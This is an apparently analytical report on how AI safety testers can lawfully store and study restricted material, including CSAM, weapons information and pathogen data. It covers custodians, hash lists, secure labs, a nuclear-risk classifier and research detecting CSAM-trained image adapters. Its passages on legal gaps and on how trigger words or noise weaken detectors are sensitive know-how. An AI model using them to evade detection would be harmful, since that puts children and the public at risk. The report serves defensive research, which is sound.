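Weapons evaluations mostly use text and data, while many weapons laws concern physical objects. The US Federal Select Agent Program, for example, regulates physical possession of dangerous pathogens and toxins but not access to their genetic sequences (Judd, 2026, *Securing the U.S. Bioeconomy*). Many of these sequences are in GenBank, a free public database.

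A laboratory that keeps samples of a regulated virus must register and follow security rules. An AI company can download the virus's sequence without permission and needs no research exemption, because having the file is not an offence. If the company hired a laboratory to make the virus and check a model's prediction, those rules would apply to the laboratory.

This distinction made more sense when turning a sequence into an organism was very difficult and few tools could learn from the data. Judd warns that combining individually low-risk datasets could help someone reconstruct a pathogen's characteristics. Proposals to restrict some pathogen data are meant to close that gap, but a tester who trains a model on public sequences today does not break the select agent rules.

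Written instructions are different from sequences. A British tester who stores a model's step-by-step answers about making a biological weapon probably holds information covered by section 58. An American colleague with the same file would not commit that offence, but British nationals and residents can commit it while working abroad. An international team should therefore check the law that applies to each person with access, as well as the law where it keeps the server.

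### Export controls and nuclear secrets

Export controls cover technical knowledge as well as goods. In the United States, one set of rules covers technology with both civilian and military uses, and another covers weapons. A company may need a licence to send controlled information abroad. It may also need one to show the information to a foreign employee in the United States, because American regulators can treat that as an export to the employee's country.

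Published information is generally exempt from export controls, so questions taken from textbooks should cause little trouble. Specialists often write the most useful evaluations, and the answer keys may contain unpublished know-how. Holding such a key is not an export, but giving it to an overseas evaluator could be. Good intentions are not a complete defence, because the government can impose civil penalties without proving intent.

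The exemption for basic research covers research that scientists intend to publish, which gives them an incentive to publish even dangerous results. A university team that keeps its results secret because they are dangerous may lose the exemption and need a licence to share them with a foreign partner.

The law controls nuclear weapons information more tightly. The US Atomic Energy Act of 1954 treats information about designing and making nuclear weapons as "Restricted Data" unless the government has declassified it. Lawyers call this information "born secret" because the definition doesn't require the government to have created it. On a literal reading, a private company's model could produce Restricted Data without a leak. It is uncertain how far the government could enforce that reading against a private company.

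Disclosing Restricted Data carries criminal penalties only if the person intends to harm the United States or help another country, or has reason to believe that disclosure would have either effect. The Espionage Act can also punish someone who knowingly keeps defence secrets without authority and does not hand them over to an official entitled to receive them. A safety researcher is unlikely to want to harm the country, but she can no longer claim ignorance of what a file contains once an expert has warned her.

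Secrecy also makes it hard to grade the test. Staff without security clearance may not know whether a model's answer about a weapon is correct. Government experts may know, but telling the developer exactly which part is correct could reveal a secret. The developer then cannot tell which answers its safeguards need to block.

Anthropic's *Nuclear safeguards for AI* describes how the company worked around this. In April 2024, Anthropic, which develops the Claude chatbot, partnered with the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the US agency responsible for nuclear weapons. NNSA staff spent a year red teaming Claude in a secure environment, then gave Anthropic a list of signs that a conversation might concern weapons development. They wrote the list at a classification level that allowed them to share it.

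Anthropic used the list to build a classifier that separates worrying conversations from ordinary ones about nuclear energy, medicine or policy. Neither side could freely share its data for testing, because the NNSA had to protect secrets and Anthropic its users' privacy. Anthropic instead took example prompts from the NNSA and generated hundreds of artificial ones. It ran them through the classifier and sent the results to the NNSA, whose experts checked the scores against the correct labels. They repeated this process to improve the classifier.

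In this test, the classifier caught 94.8% of the harmful prompts and flagged none of the harmless ones, for an overall accuracy of 96.2%. These figures imply that nearly three-quarters of the prompts were harmful, although such conversations are rare in real use. The test used only a few hundred prompts, and too few of them were harmless to measure how often the classifier would raise a false alarm. Anthropic found false alarms after deployment, when news from the Middle East led users to discuss nuclear weapons. A second tool that reviewed several flagged conversations together recognised them as harmless.

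According to Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025), the partnership had also spent more than a year looking for ways to deploy Claude safely in top secret environments. The partnership shows that a government can help build a safeguard without giving a company its secrets. The published figures measure the classifier, not how much Claude knew about nuclear weapons when the NNSA tested it.

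### The categories compared

The table gives the position for a tester without special authorisation. CSAM is there for comparison.

| Material and law | Is possession a crime? | Does intent or purpose matter? | Is research a defence? | Is there a duty to report? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CSAM, US federal | Yes | The holder must know; a good motive is no defence | No | Yes, for online providers |
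| Terrorist instructions, UK | Yes, and so is viewing online | No terrorist purpose needed; a good purpose may be an excuse | Yes, academic research | Only for knowledge of attack plans |
| Intimate images of adults, England and Wales | No, but creating or sharing can be | Consent matters most | Not named | No |
| Intimate images of adults, US federal | No, but publishing can be | Intent to harm, or actual harm | Yes, for good-faith scientific disclosure | No |
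| Extreme pornography, England and Wales | Yes | A legitimate reason is a defence | Not named, but may be a legitimate reason | No |
| Pathogen sequences, US select agent rules | No | No | Not needed | No |
| Export-controlled information, US | No, but unlicensed transfer can be | Not for civil penalties | Research meant for publication is generally exempt | No general duty |
| Nuclear weapons secrets, US | It can be | Yes, for criminal penalties | No | The holder may have to hand them over |

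## How can the data be stored and used without giving researchers copies?

Researchers can often get the results they need from a dangerous file that they cannot hold themselves. A custodian, meaning a body that may lawfully hold illegal or restricted material, can share fingerprints of its files, run other people's software on them, or let approved people examine them on its premises. Outsiders need their own copies only if none of these is enough, and they then take on the legal risk and the cost of guarding the copies.

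### Sharing fingerprints

Before a company can use hash matching, someone at the custodian has to look at each file. NCMEC's analysts label the files that companies report, and its systems then recognise the same files when they arrive again. At the IWF, an assessor views and grades each file, and software then creates the hash. A five-person quality team, which answers to a different director, checks the grading, according to the IWF's *Our Methodology and Data Standards*.

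The British police have their own collection, the Child Abuse Image Database (CAID). One force quoted in the Home Office's *Child Abuse Image Database (CAID)* (2024) used to take up to three days to review a case with 10,000 images, but can now finish in an hour by matching the images against CAID.

| | NCMEC | IWF | CAID |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where the files come from | Reports from companies and the public | Public reports, its own searches and CAID | Police seizures, foreign police and the IWF |
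| Size | More than 12.1 million hashes | 3,224,085 hashes | Millions of files |
| Main users | 78 companies | 54 member organisations | British police and border officers |

The first two sizes are for the end of 2025, and the IWF's figures come from its *All-time hash data*. Adding up the totals would not give the number of known images, because the lists overlap. The IWF and CAID exchange data, and NCMEC's platform also offers the IWF's PhotoDNA hashes, according to the IWF's *Landmark data sharing agreement to help safeguard victims of sexual abuse imagery*.

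NCMEC has let outsiders check the files on its list without the files leaving its site. In 2023 it hired Concentrix, a content moderation company, to review all 538,922 images and videos then on the list. Nine moderators worked at NCMEC's secure site in Rochester, New York, and each file got two independent reviews. Concentrix (2024) reported that 99.99% met the federal definition of child pornography. NCMEC removed the 59 exceptions, which included five cartoons, two damaged videos and two files in which the moderators could not tell whether the person shown was a child or an adult.

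The audit took eight weeks. If the moderators shared the work equally and worked eight-hour days, they spent about four to six seconds on each review, even though six in ten files were videos. That is long enough to spot an obvious mistake but not to determine someone's age when it is unclear. The audit checked only whether the listed files belonged on the list, so it could not show which illegal files were missing.

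Hash lists miss a lot of material. British border officers can scan a phone for files in the Child Abuse Image Database (CAID) in about 15 seconds, and the software alerts them to a match without showing the picture. But a phone that holds only newly made abuse images will pass the scan, according to the government's factsheet on the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*.

Lists also leave out pictures of people whose age is uncertain. The IWF assessed more than 600,000 files from CAID in 2025 and judged a significant proportion non-criminal, because they fell below the legal threshold or because it could not be sure they showed a child. In October 2025 it began sorting some of these pictures into an "exploitative" category, which reached more than 72,000 images in just over two months. It created the category for internal use and plans to share it with companies later.

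Companies use different hash formats for videos, and a database cannot automatically translate one into another. In 2022 the Tech Coalition, an industry group for child safety, began a project with NCMEC, Meta and Google to address this problem. The coalition's *Building bridges between hash systems to combat CSAM* describes the project.

### Sending software to the custodian

A classifier has to learn from the pictures themselves, so hashes are not enough to build one. A developer without the right to hold the pictures can send its software to a custodian, which runs it and returns the results.

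Thorn's engineers have to wait for feedback from such partners, and the delays add up. Suppose a classifier keeps mistaking beach photographs for abuse images. If a partner takes three days to review each new version, ten attempts to fix the problem take a month.

David Rust-Smith of Thorn told Mithani that having to coordinate with an outside partner was "probably one of the most unique challenges to this work". According to Mithani, NCMEC is the only group the federal government has authorised to handle CSAM, so an American developer cannot take its software to a faster custodian.

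British police have a laboratory for this kind of work, which the Metropolitan Police hosts in London. Harrison (2023), in *Online child sexual abuse and exploitation (OCSAE) innovation lab*, describes the procedure:

1. The Home Office asks suppliers for proposals to solve a problem that the police have identified.
2. The laboratory copies some of CAID's images, with their grades and hashes but without victim data or case references, onto a system with no connection to public networks or other police systems.
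3. Police staff run the supplier's software on the images. The supplier's employees may help under supervision, but they cannot see the CAID data.
4. A police officer checks that any output contains no images or personal data before it leaves the laboratory.

The supplier also receives a report on how well its product performed. The laboratory is separate from the live database, so faulty software cannot damage police evidence.

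The laboratory processes data only for law enforcement, so a company testing the safety of its own image generator would probably not qualify. The laboratory's output check also works better for a table of scores, which an officer can read, than for a trained classifier, because nobody can tell by looking at the classifier's weights whether it has memorised a picture.

Medical researchers have taken the same approach much further with OpenSAFELY, a system for analysing English patients' records. Researchers at the University of Oxford and the London School of Hygiene & Tropical Medicine built it in 2020 with the companies that store GPs' records. It is a secure research environment, a computing system in which approved users can run analyses but cannot take the data out.

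Suppose a researcher wants to know whether people with asthma were more likely to die of COVID-19. She writes her program on her own computer and tests it on dummy data, which has the same structure as the real records but describes invented patients. She then submits the program, and OpenSAFELY runs it in the data centre where the records already are. She never sees an individual patient's record. Before she can take her tables away, trained staff check them for small numbers that might identify someone. OpenSAFELY also publishes the code and a log of what each project ran.

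The first OpenSAFELY study covered 17 million adults, so the method works on a large scale. It would be harder to use for CSAM. Engineers can safely test software on fictional patient records, but realistic fictional abuse images are illegal, so they would have to test on lawful pictures, on which the software may perform differently. Publishing a detector's code could also help offenders evade it. A custodian could still copy OpenSAFELY's division of work, in which outsiders write the program, the custodian runs it and trained staff check the output.

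### Inspecting the files on site

Sometimes an expert has to see the files. In American criminal cases, section 3509(m) of Title 18, which Congress added in 2006, requires CSAM to stay in the custody of the government or the court. A judge must refuse a defendant's request for a copy if the government makes the material "reasonably available", which means giving the defendant, the defence lawyer and any proposed expert witness ample opportunity to examine it at a government facility.

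The rule shows that people can examine CSAM thoroughly, even when someone's liberty is at stake, without taking it away. But the facility has to suit the work. In *United States v. Knellinger* (2007), a federal judge in Virginia ordered prosecutors to give the defence a copy because its video experts could not realistically move their equipment to the government's premises. AI researchers would have a similar problem if a custodian offered them a desk and a screen but not the processors needed to run a large model.

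Section 3509(m) applies only to criminal proceedings, so it gives safety researchers no right to enter a government facility. A law on AI testing could use the same terms.

### Storing restricted files safely

Some organisations have to hold the files, including hotlines, online services that must preserve what they have reported and, once the regulations exist, Britain's authorised testers. NIST, the American standards agency, publishes a widely used catalogue of security measures, SP 800-53. It covers most of what these organisations need, although NIST did not write it for abuse images or AI tests.

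| Practice | Published standard | What the standard leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Separate system | SP 800-53, on boundary protection | Whether to cut the system off from the internet completely |
| Encryption | SP 800-53, and FIPS 140-3 for the encryption software | Who should hold the keys |
| Named users | SP 800-53, on account management | Who deserves access |
| Two-person access | SP 800-53, as "dual authorization" | When to use it, because NIST treats it as optional |
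| Logs | SP 800-53, on audit and accountability | How long to keep them |
| Retention limits | None for test outputs | The number of days |
| Verified deletion | NIST SP 800-88 | What to do about models trained on the files |
| Outside audit | SP 800-53, on independent assessors | Whether the auditors may see the files |

Under two-person access, the system opens a file only after a second person approves the request. This slows the work, but it is the best protection against an employee who wants to keep illegal images for personal use or sell a dangerous dataset. Encryption alone would not stop such an employee, because the job comes with a working key.

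Logs should be stored where the people they record cannot alter them, and kept for longer than the data. According to Harrison, however, the police laboratory in London will destroy its audit logs when it closes, so an investigator could not use them afterwards to find out who had opened a file.

Custodians need to plan for deletion from the start. The London laboratory periodically refreshes its copy of CAID, which removes any image that has been deleted from CAID, but it cannot remove an individual image between refreshes. A custodian that expects corrections should be able to find and delete every copy of a given file.

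If the custodian encrypts each file with a separate key, it can destroy a file's key to make every encrypted copy of that file unreadable, including those on backup tapes. NIST calls this "cryptographic erase". It fails if somebody has saved an unencrypted copy or kept the key, so the custodian has to check for both.

### One file from detection to destruction

Suppose an American AI company is downloading pictures to train a model, and one of them matches a hash on NCMEC's list. The company's software moves the picture to a locked store, keeps it out of the training set and records its hash, its web address and the time, all without an engineer opening the file. The software also searches temporary folders and backups for other copies.

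The company then reports the picture to NCMEC, as federal law requires, and explains that it came from training data. The report should include the web address, so that NCMEC can ask the website to remove the picture. NCMEC sent more than 172,000 removal notices in 2025, and sites took an average of 2.6 days to act. Amazon's reports on training data that year did not include enough information for NCMEC to request removals, but NCMEC says they improved significantly in early 2026.

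The REPORT Act also requires the company to follow NIST's Cybersecurity Framework, a general guide to managing security risks, during the year it must preserve the picture.

When the year ends, an employee checks whether the police have asked for more time. If they have not, two people approve the deletion, destroy the key and confirm that no readable copy remains. They keep a record of the hash, the report and the deletion so that the company can later explain what happened to the picture.

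### Cloud storage

Many police forces hold more digital evidence than they can store themselves, but a cloud company that stores CSAM for them also possesses it. The REPORT Act had shielded companies that store data for NCMEC from most liability, but not companies that store it for the police, according to *Blackburn, Klobuchar Bill to Strengthen Investigation of Child Exploitation Passes Senate* (Office of Senator Marsha Blackburn, 2026).

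The Safe Cloud Storage Act fills that gap. The Senate passed its own version on 20 May 2026, and Congress later approved the House version, H.R. 7834. President Trump signed it on 2 December (The White House, *Congressional Bills H.R. 2302, H.R. 2400, H.R. 5254, H.R. 7834*, 2026).

The May text, the U.S. Senate's *Safe Cloud Storage Act* (2026), protects "approved vendors" from lawsuits and criminal charges over storage work for police and prosecutors. A vendor loses this protection if it is negligent or uses the files for an unrelated purpose. It must:

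- use end-to-end encryption or an equivalent;
- let as few employees as possible reach the files, and list those who do;
- open files only with the agency's consent, to provide maintenance, technical help or forensic processing;
- keep the files in the United States unless the agency agrees to move them for an investigation;
- pass an independent security audit every year and promptly fix any problems.

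*The Safe Cloud Storage Act's “Approved Vendors” Are Approved by Nobody* (Bureaucracy Times, 2026) points out that no government body certifies an "approved" vendor, which needs only a contract and a letter to the Justice Department. Under the Senate text, the letter names the vendor and the agency but does not have to include the audit's results.

The audit must cover encryption, the number of employees with access and general security, but the Senate text does not require the auditor to check whether employees opened files only with the agency's consent. This is the rule a dishonest employee would be most likely to break. The text also sets minimum periods for keeping evidence but does not specify how to destroy it afterwards.

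The act covers only work for police and prosecutors, so it does not help AI developers store the results of their own tests. It may help police forces run detection software on evidence in the cloud, since vendors may provide analytical and forensic support.

Britain may also move its evidence to the cloud. CAID could previously run only in police-owned data centres, but its hosting contract was due to expire in early 2026. The Stack reported that the Home Office was looking for a new host as confidence in the largest cloud companies grew.

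### Guidance for AI developers

The Tech Coalition's *How red teaming can help reduce child safety risks in generative AI* (2026) advises companies to test with lawful stand-ins where they cannot test directly. It also advises them to set up reporting procedures before they start, because even a lawful test can unexpectedly produce illegal content.

The coalition has created a template for reporting AI-generated CSAM to NCMEC, including images from red teaming. It lets the sender tell NCMEC and the police that a red-teaming image came from a test and that there is no typical suspect or victim. Otherwise they might waste time searching for a child who does not exist. If a tester recognises a real child in an output, the report should say so.

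The guidance also warns against judging a model by the number of harmful outputs alone, since 500 failures in 1,000 attempts is a much higher failure rate than 500 in 10 million. A company's test log therefore needs to record every attempt, including those the model refused. The guidance is much less useful on storage, because it does not cover who may open an illegal output, how long to keep it or how to destroy it.

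AISI and Thorn published a broader protocol, *Recommended Practice for AI-G CSEA Prevention* (AI-generated child sexual exploitation and abuse), in December 2025. According to Thorn (2025), it covers an AI system's whole life, from training to content moderation. It recommends ways to make models harder to misuse, and recommends that the platforms hosting them monitor misuse and control access. AISI lists reliably detecting CSAM in training data and model outputs among the problems the protocol leaves unsolved.

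The protocol is voluntary. In a written answer to Parliament titled *Artificial Intelligence*, Narayan (2026), a junior technology minister, did not commit the government to making it compulsory but said "no option is off the table". He added that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta had signed up to the principles of earlier versions. In March 2024 the engineering body IEEE approved work on a recommended practice for child safety in generative AI, so a formal industry standard may follow.

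### Protecting the people who look

Custodians can spare researchers from seeing the files, but their own staff still have to look at them. In 2014 Michael Bourke and Sarah Craun published a survey of American investigators of internet crimes against children. About a quarter had high or severe symptoms of secondary traumatic stress, which can follow from exposure to other people's trauma. Investigators who saw disturbing material more often tended to have more symptoms, though a survey cannot prove that the material caused them.

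Checking a list carefully increases this exposure. NCMEC's analysts had already reviewed each file at least three times, and the Concentrix audit added two more reviews, for a total of at least five, possibly by some of the same people. Companies need accurate lists, so somebody has to check them, but auditors could check a random sample instead of the whole list. A sample would show that the list was reliable if the error rate was as low as the one Concentrix found, but it would miss most of the individual mistakes.

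Hash matching reduces exposure most clearly, because staff do not have to grade the same file twice. Only 48% of the 29.4 million images and 28% of the videos that companies sent to NCMEC in 2025 were unique. Images of one child have appeared more than 1.4 million times in submissions over 20 years.

Custodians can also ask staff to record less. The IWF records the age and sex of each child in a single image, but for a video it records only the most severe category of abuse and whether the video is AI-generated or "self-generated", meaning that no abuser was physically present. Its assessors therefore do not have to study every child in a long recording, but the data on videos is less detailed than a classifier developer might want.

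Concentrix limited its moderators to reviewing files for about 40 to 65% of their working week, gave them regular breaks and had a certified wellness coordinator among their supervisors. These precautions are sensible, but the company did not report how the moderators felt during or after the audit, so readers cannot tell from its account whether the precautions worked.

Google researchers reported experiments in 2019 in which showing moderators violent and extremist images in grey instead of colour reduced the emotional effect, while reviewers found fully blurred images difficult to work with. The same may be true of abuse images, but a reviewer who has to judge a child's age or notice an injury may need to see some of them in colour.

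## Can a model be tested for abuse imagery without producing any?

Researchers can now check LoRA adapters, the small add-on files that specialise an image model, for signs of CSAM without generating a picture. Two teams published methods for doing this in 2026. Both methods are designed to infer what an adapter was trained on, which is a narrower question than what a model can do. Neither works on an unmodified base model, so researchers have to reason about base models from experiments with harmless pictures.

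### Why platforms need to check the files

Websites that host adapters mostly remove harmful ones after somebody reports them. Some also block uploads that match a list of known CSAM models. Kale and colleagues point out that cryptographic hashes miss slightly altered adapters.

Descriptions are no more reliable, because uploaders can write whatever they like in them. *Detecting CSAM Text-to-Image LoRAs From Weights* (Africa, Heine and colleagues, UK AISI, July 2026) surveyed the descriptions and training records of 63,288 adapters on one large platform. Only 21% came from software that keeps a detailed record of the training. Another 45% came from software that records little more than the base model, the number of training steps and a trigger word, which users type to activate what the adapter has learnt. The team did not run its detector on these adapters, so the survey does not show how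 many are harmful.

Most testers can't legally prompt an adapter to see what it makes when they suspect the output is CSAM. Prompting could also fail, because the prompts that produce illegal images may be obfuscated, as *Detecting inappropriate material used to train AI image generation models* (2026) notes. There are also too many adapters to test by hand. Users of Civitai alone have trained hundreds of thousands in a single month.

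### How Gaussian probing works

In April 2026, Suriyakumar, Sekhari and colleagues from MIT, Boston University and Thorn introduced a method called Gaussian probing in *Evaluation without Generation*.

An image model such as Stable Diffusion starts from random noise and removes a little of it at each step until a picture remains. At every step the data passes through the model's layers, and each layer produces a long list of numbers called activations. Earlier research had found that these numbers carry information about the content of the picture. Attaching an adapter changes them, and Gaussian probing measures the result:

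1. The tester attaches the adapter to its base model and feeds in random noise, with no prompt.
2. The model carries out its noise-removal steps while the tester records the activations at chosen layers.
3. The tester averages the activations over all the steps, repeats the process with fresh noise and averages again.
4. A classifier, trained on adapters whose content is already known, sorts the result into a category.

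In its simplest form, the average is:

Φ(Δ) = (1/m) Σⱼ [ (1/T) Σₜ H(Δ, νⱼ, t) ]

Here Δ is the adapter, νⱼ is the j-th sample of noise, and H is the list of activations at step t. The inner sum averages over the T steps for one sample, and the outer sum averages over the m samples. Φ is therefore a list of numbers that describes how the model typically responds to noise with the adapter attached. As m grows, the effect of any one sample shrinks and Φ settles towards a fixed value.

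The classifier is a simple one that multiplies each number in Φ by a learnt weight and adds up the results. The team had a mathematical reason to expect this to be enough. When an adapter changes the model only slightly, the activations shift roughly in proportion:

H(Δ) − H(0) ≈ J × Δ

J measures how sensitive the activations are to each of the model's weights. A LoRA adapter changes the weights in only a few independent directions, so the activations can also shift in only a few. If harmful and harmless adapters shift the activations in different directions, a simple rule should separate the two groups. The directions might not differ, so experiments are needed to check.

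Suriyakumar and colleagues used random noise partly because image models start from noise, so the test does not depend on guessing what users will type. Some related methods adjust their inputs to make the classifier as accurate as possible. The team avoided this because an adjusted input might lead the model to generate CSAM, and searching for such an input might look like intent to create it.

In MIT's *New method aims to keep kids safe from illegal AI-generated content*, Suriyakumar says the team "never run the model all the way to the end". Where they stop could matter legally. Stable Diffusion works on a compressed version of the picture and decodes it only at the end, but American and British guidance treats data that a computer can convert into an image as equivalent to the image. So a nearly finished picture might count as an image even if nobody decodes it. A platform that adopts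 the method should take legal advice on how far to run the model and keep only the averages.

### The trial on adult pornography

Both teams mainly report their results as AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. AUROC is the probability that a detector gives a randomly chosen harmful adapter a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect detector gives 1. AUROC measures how well a detector ranks adapters, but a platform that blocks uploads above a certain score cannot work out from AUROC alone how many mistakes to expect.

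Suriyakumar and colleagues first trained 1,000 adapters on ordinary pictures and 1,000 on adult pornography. They varied the training settings at random so that the classifier could not use them to tell the two groups apart. The base models were Stable Diffusion 1.5, the larger SDXL 1.0 and the much larger FLUX.1-dev. Gaussian probing separated the groups almost perfectly, which the team regards as the best anyone could hope for under controlled conditions.

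They then made the test harder by holding back whole collections of pictures, so the classifier had to judge adapters trained on collections it had never encountered. A simpler method, which classifies a compressed copy of the adapter's weights, did better than Gaussian probing on two of the three base models. But on those two models it could also tell one collection of harmless pictures from another, so it was partly recognising the collections, which would not help with an offender's private one. Gaussian probing was close to chance at telling harmless collections apart, as it should be if it responds to the type of content.

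The simpler method also had a weakness on real adapters. Pornographic adapters on Civitai tended to change the base model more strongly than ordinary ones did, and the classifier used the strength of the change as a shortcut. Rescaling the weights of SDXL adapters to remove that clue lowered the simpler method's AUROC from 0.920 to 0.832, while Gaussian probing's rose from 0.924 to 0.943.

### The trial on CSAM adapters

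For the main study, the team compared about 1,000 ordinary and pornographic adapters from Civitai with adapters that offenders had specialised for CSAM. Authorised bodies kept the CSAM adapters throughout, so the researchers never possessed them, and they did not train any of their own. Because of these restrictions and the large amount of compute FLUX.1-dev needs, the team used only 4 samples of noise per adapter on that model, compared with 512 on the other two.

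Gaussian probing had a recall of 100%, meaning it identified every CSAM adapter tested. The sample was small, so the true recall could be lower.

| Base model | CSAM adapters tested | Detected | Lowest true recall consistent with the result (95% confidence) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 18 | 18 | 85% |
| SDXL 1.0 | 34 | 34 | 92% |
| FLUX.1-dev | 74 | 74 | 96% |

The last column is calculated from the chance that a detector with true recall p catches all 18 adapters, which is p¹⁸. A detector with 85% recall would do this about 5% of the time (0.85¹⁸ ≈ 0.05), and with a much lower recall a perfect score would be very unlikely. A detector that catches 18 out of 18 therefore probably has a true recall of at least 85%, but at 85% it would still miss about one harmful adapter in seven.

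The calculation assumes that the 18 adapters are independent and typical of those in circulation. If one offender made several of them, the classifier may have trained on some and recognised the others by that offender's habits, which would make the evidence weaker than the calculation implies.

The harmful and harmless adapters also came from different sources. The harmless ones came from Civitai, while Suriyakumar and colleagues withhold the source of the CSAM adapters. The classifier could have learnt differences between the sources, such as the training software or the version of the base model. The trial on pornography suggests that Gaussian probing relies less on such clues than the simpler method does, but nobody has run the same check on CSAM. The researchers present the result as evidence that the groups can be separated, and do not claim near-perfect detection in real use.

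The paper is less clear about false alarms. The main text reports the highest rate on FLUX.1-dev, where the classifier wrongly labelled 4.21% of ordinary adapters and 1.90% of pornographic ones as CSAM. The error chart's caption gives rates of under 1% for ordinary adapters on the two Stable Diffusion models, and 2–4% for pornographic adapters. The figures are consistent if the caption rounds 1.90% up to 2% and the higher rates for pornographic adapters come from the Stable Diffusion models. Either way, the rates range from under 1% to just over 4%.

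The team points out that some of the pornographic adapters the classifier flagged may have been CSAM adapters that Civitai had missed, in which case the true error rate would be lower.

### False alarms when harm is rare

Because most uploads are harmless, a detector with a 1% false alarm rate can still produce more false alarms than correct ones. Suppose that 1 in 1,000 adapters is specialised for CSAM and a platform receives 100,000 adapters. Even if the detector catches all 100 harmful adapters, it will also flag about 999 of the 99,900 harmless ones.

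| False alarm rate | False alarms | Share of flagged adapters that are harmful |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 100 | 50% |
| 1% | 999 | 9% |
| 4.21% | 4,206 | 2% |

If the classifier wrongly flagged 1% of harmless adapters, about ten out of eleven flagged adapters would be harmless. The platform would need a false-positive rate of about 0.1% before half its flags were correct, and the study was too small to establish a rate that low. Even if the classifier had made no mistakes on 1,000 harmless adapters, the true rate could still have been as high as 0.3%.

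Moderators usually identify false alarms by looking at the flagged item. To check a flagged adapter this way, they would have to generate pictures with it, which could be a crime. They can instead look at the uploader's sample pictures and description, or refer the adapter to the police or another body that may lawfully test it. That body would be overwhelmed if it received a thousand harmless adapters for every hundred harmful ones.

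A platform could therefore reasonably delay a flagged adapter while somebody checks the account's history, since a delay does little harm to an innocent artist, but it should not accuse the artist of a serious crime because of the detector's score. Flags would be more reliable if the platform scanned only adapters that already looked suspicious. If 1 in 10 of those were harmful, about 92% of the flags from a detector with a 1% false alarm rate would be correct.

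### Reading the weights without running the model

AISI's method reads the adapter's weights directly, without running the model, so it works on an ordinary computer and produces no images, not even partial ones.

A LoRA adapter consists of a set of updates, each of which is a grid of numbers that the software adds to one part of the base model. A standard technique called singular value decomposition splits an update, ΔW, into simpler pieces:

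ΔW = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

Each piece has an input pattern v, an output direction u and a strength σ. When the data passing through the model resembles v, the piece pushes the model's output in the direction u. The AISI team takes u₁, the output direction of the strongest piece, from each update and joins these directions into one list. For Stable Diffusion 1.5, the list has 12,480 numbers from 16 updates. A simple classifier then assigns the list to a category.

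The team chose u₁ because it should reflect what the adapter adds to a picture. In an idealised adapter that has learnt one subject, the update has a single piece, in which the pattern v detects the trigger and the direction u adds the subject. Changing the trigger word alters v and changing the adapter's strength alters σ, but u stays the same. A classifier that used u₁ reached an AUROC of 0.979, compared with 0.822 for one that used v₁ on the same test.

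Africa and colleagues trained their detectors only on benign proxies, which are lawful, harmless stand-ins for something researchers cannot study directly. They made 957 adapters for Stable Diffusion 1.5, each trained on one subject from seven categories: faces grouped by apparent age, groups of animal species, birds, scenes, objects, textures and land cover. The classifier sorted the adapters into these categories with an average AUROC of 0.976. When the team shuffled the labels, the score fell to 0.50, the level expected from guessing.

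The result most relevant to child safety came from the 300 face adapters. Using computer-generated faces from one collection, the classifier distinguished adapters trained on children, youths and adults with an AUROC of 0.993, compared with 0.967 for Gaussian probing. Across all seven categories, Gaussian probing scored 0.986, slightly better than AISI's method. Combining the two raised the overall score to between 0.993 and 0.995, so each method detects something the other misses.

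The team also tried to hide what the adapters had learnt. Adding random noise as large as the weights barely affected the age detector. Hiding a person's age behind a trigger word affected it more, lowering the AUROC to 0.83, although adapters trained on children were still the easiest to identify, at 0.96. The paper compares the 0.83 with a chance level of 0.33, but guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5, as the team's results with shuffled labels show. The detector still did much better than chance, but by a smaller margin than the paper implies.

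Another experiment suggests that part of the 0.976 comes from recognising collections of pictures. Most categories had a collection to themselves, so a classifier could score well by learning the look of each collection. The team trained a bird detector on birds from one collection and tested it on birds from another. The AUROC was 0.77, and 0.85 when the collections were swapped, compared with 0.957 when the detector had trained on both. The detector had learnt something about birds, but it would probably do worse on adapters from unfamiliar sources than the 0.976 suggests.

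The age detector rarely raised false alarms on unrelated material. It did not confidently assign an age group to any of 627 adapters trained on subjects such as birds and textures, or to any of 100 trained on people with no age label. The team counts the result on people as a success, but unless each adapter mixed people of many ages, it could also mean that the detector works poorly on faces unlike those it was trained on.

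| | Gaussian probing | AISI's method |
|---|---|---|
| What it reads | Activations while the model processes noise | The adapter's weights |
| Does the model run? | Yes, without a prompt | No |
| Training examples | Real CSAM adapters, which authorised bodies held | Harmless adapters only |
| Results on CSAM adapters | Detected all 126, across three base models | Not tested |

Anyone can lawfully build AISI's detector, which is its main advantage. When a new base model comes out, a platform could train harmless adapters for it within days, whereas with Gaussian probing it would have to wait until offenders had made real CSAM adapters for that model. But nobody has published evidence that AISI's detector finds CSAM adapters. A custodian that already holds some could test this by running the detector on them and releasing only the scores.

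Even a perfect age detector would not work as a CSAM detector, because it would presumably also flag an adapter that a parent had trained on family photographs. A platform could add a second detector for sexual content and investigate adapters that trigger both, but the AISI team did not test any adapter that combined the two.

### Does a model combine what it has learnt?

Benign proxies are also the main way to study base models. A developer can lawfully check whether a model can depict children in ordinary scenes and whether it can depict adult nudity. A model that can do both may also be able to combine them. Experiments with harmless subjects show that this depends on how many examples the model has learnt from and how hard the user tries.

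Kale and colleagues ran an experiment with blonde hair and glasses in which no training picture showed both. They trained each model on 4,000 pictures of blonde people and varied the number of pictures of people in glasses. With 750 pictures of people in glasses, about 0.1% of the model's outputs showed a blonde person in glasses, compared with 1.5% with 1,000. A model that has learnt both subjects may therefore almost never combine them by itself if the number of training pictures of one subject is below some threshold.

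The threshold gives little protection against somebody who wants the combination. In a second experiment, with black hair, the team steered the model towards both features. The model then combined them in 27% of outputs after training on only 250 pictures of glasses, and in about 9% after training on 64. Hair colour may explain part of the difference between the two experiments, because the team did not report the same test for both. But a developer who finds no combinations in a model's ordinary outputs has not shown that the model can't make them.

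These models were small and made small pictures. *Evaluating Concept Filtering Defenses against Child Sexual Abuse Material Generation* tested the idea on the Stable Diffusion architecture, using a child wearing glasses as the proxy for CSAM. Cretu and colleagues chose glasses because, like nudity, they can change how recognisable a person is and whether viewers think the person is a child. They tried to remove every child from two training sets of pictures, trained models on what was left, and asked people to judge whether the outputs showed a child in glasses.

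The filter caught 93.9% of the pictures of children in the first collection, the best result of the more than 20 methods the team compared. It missed about 9,800 and also removed many pictures without children. In the second, much larger collection, it caught 87.3% and missed roughly 519,000.

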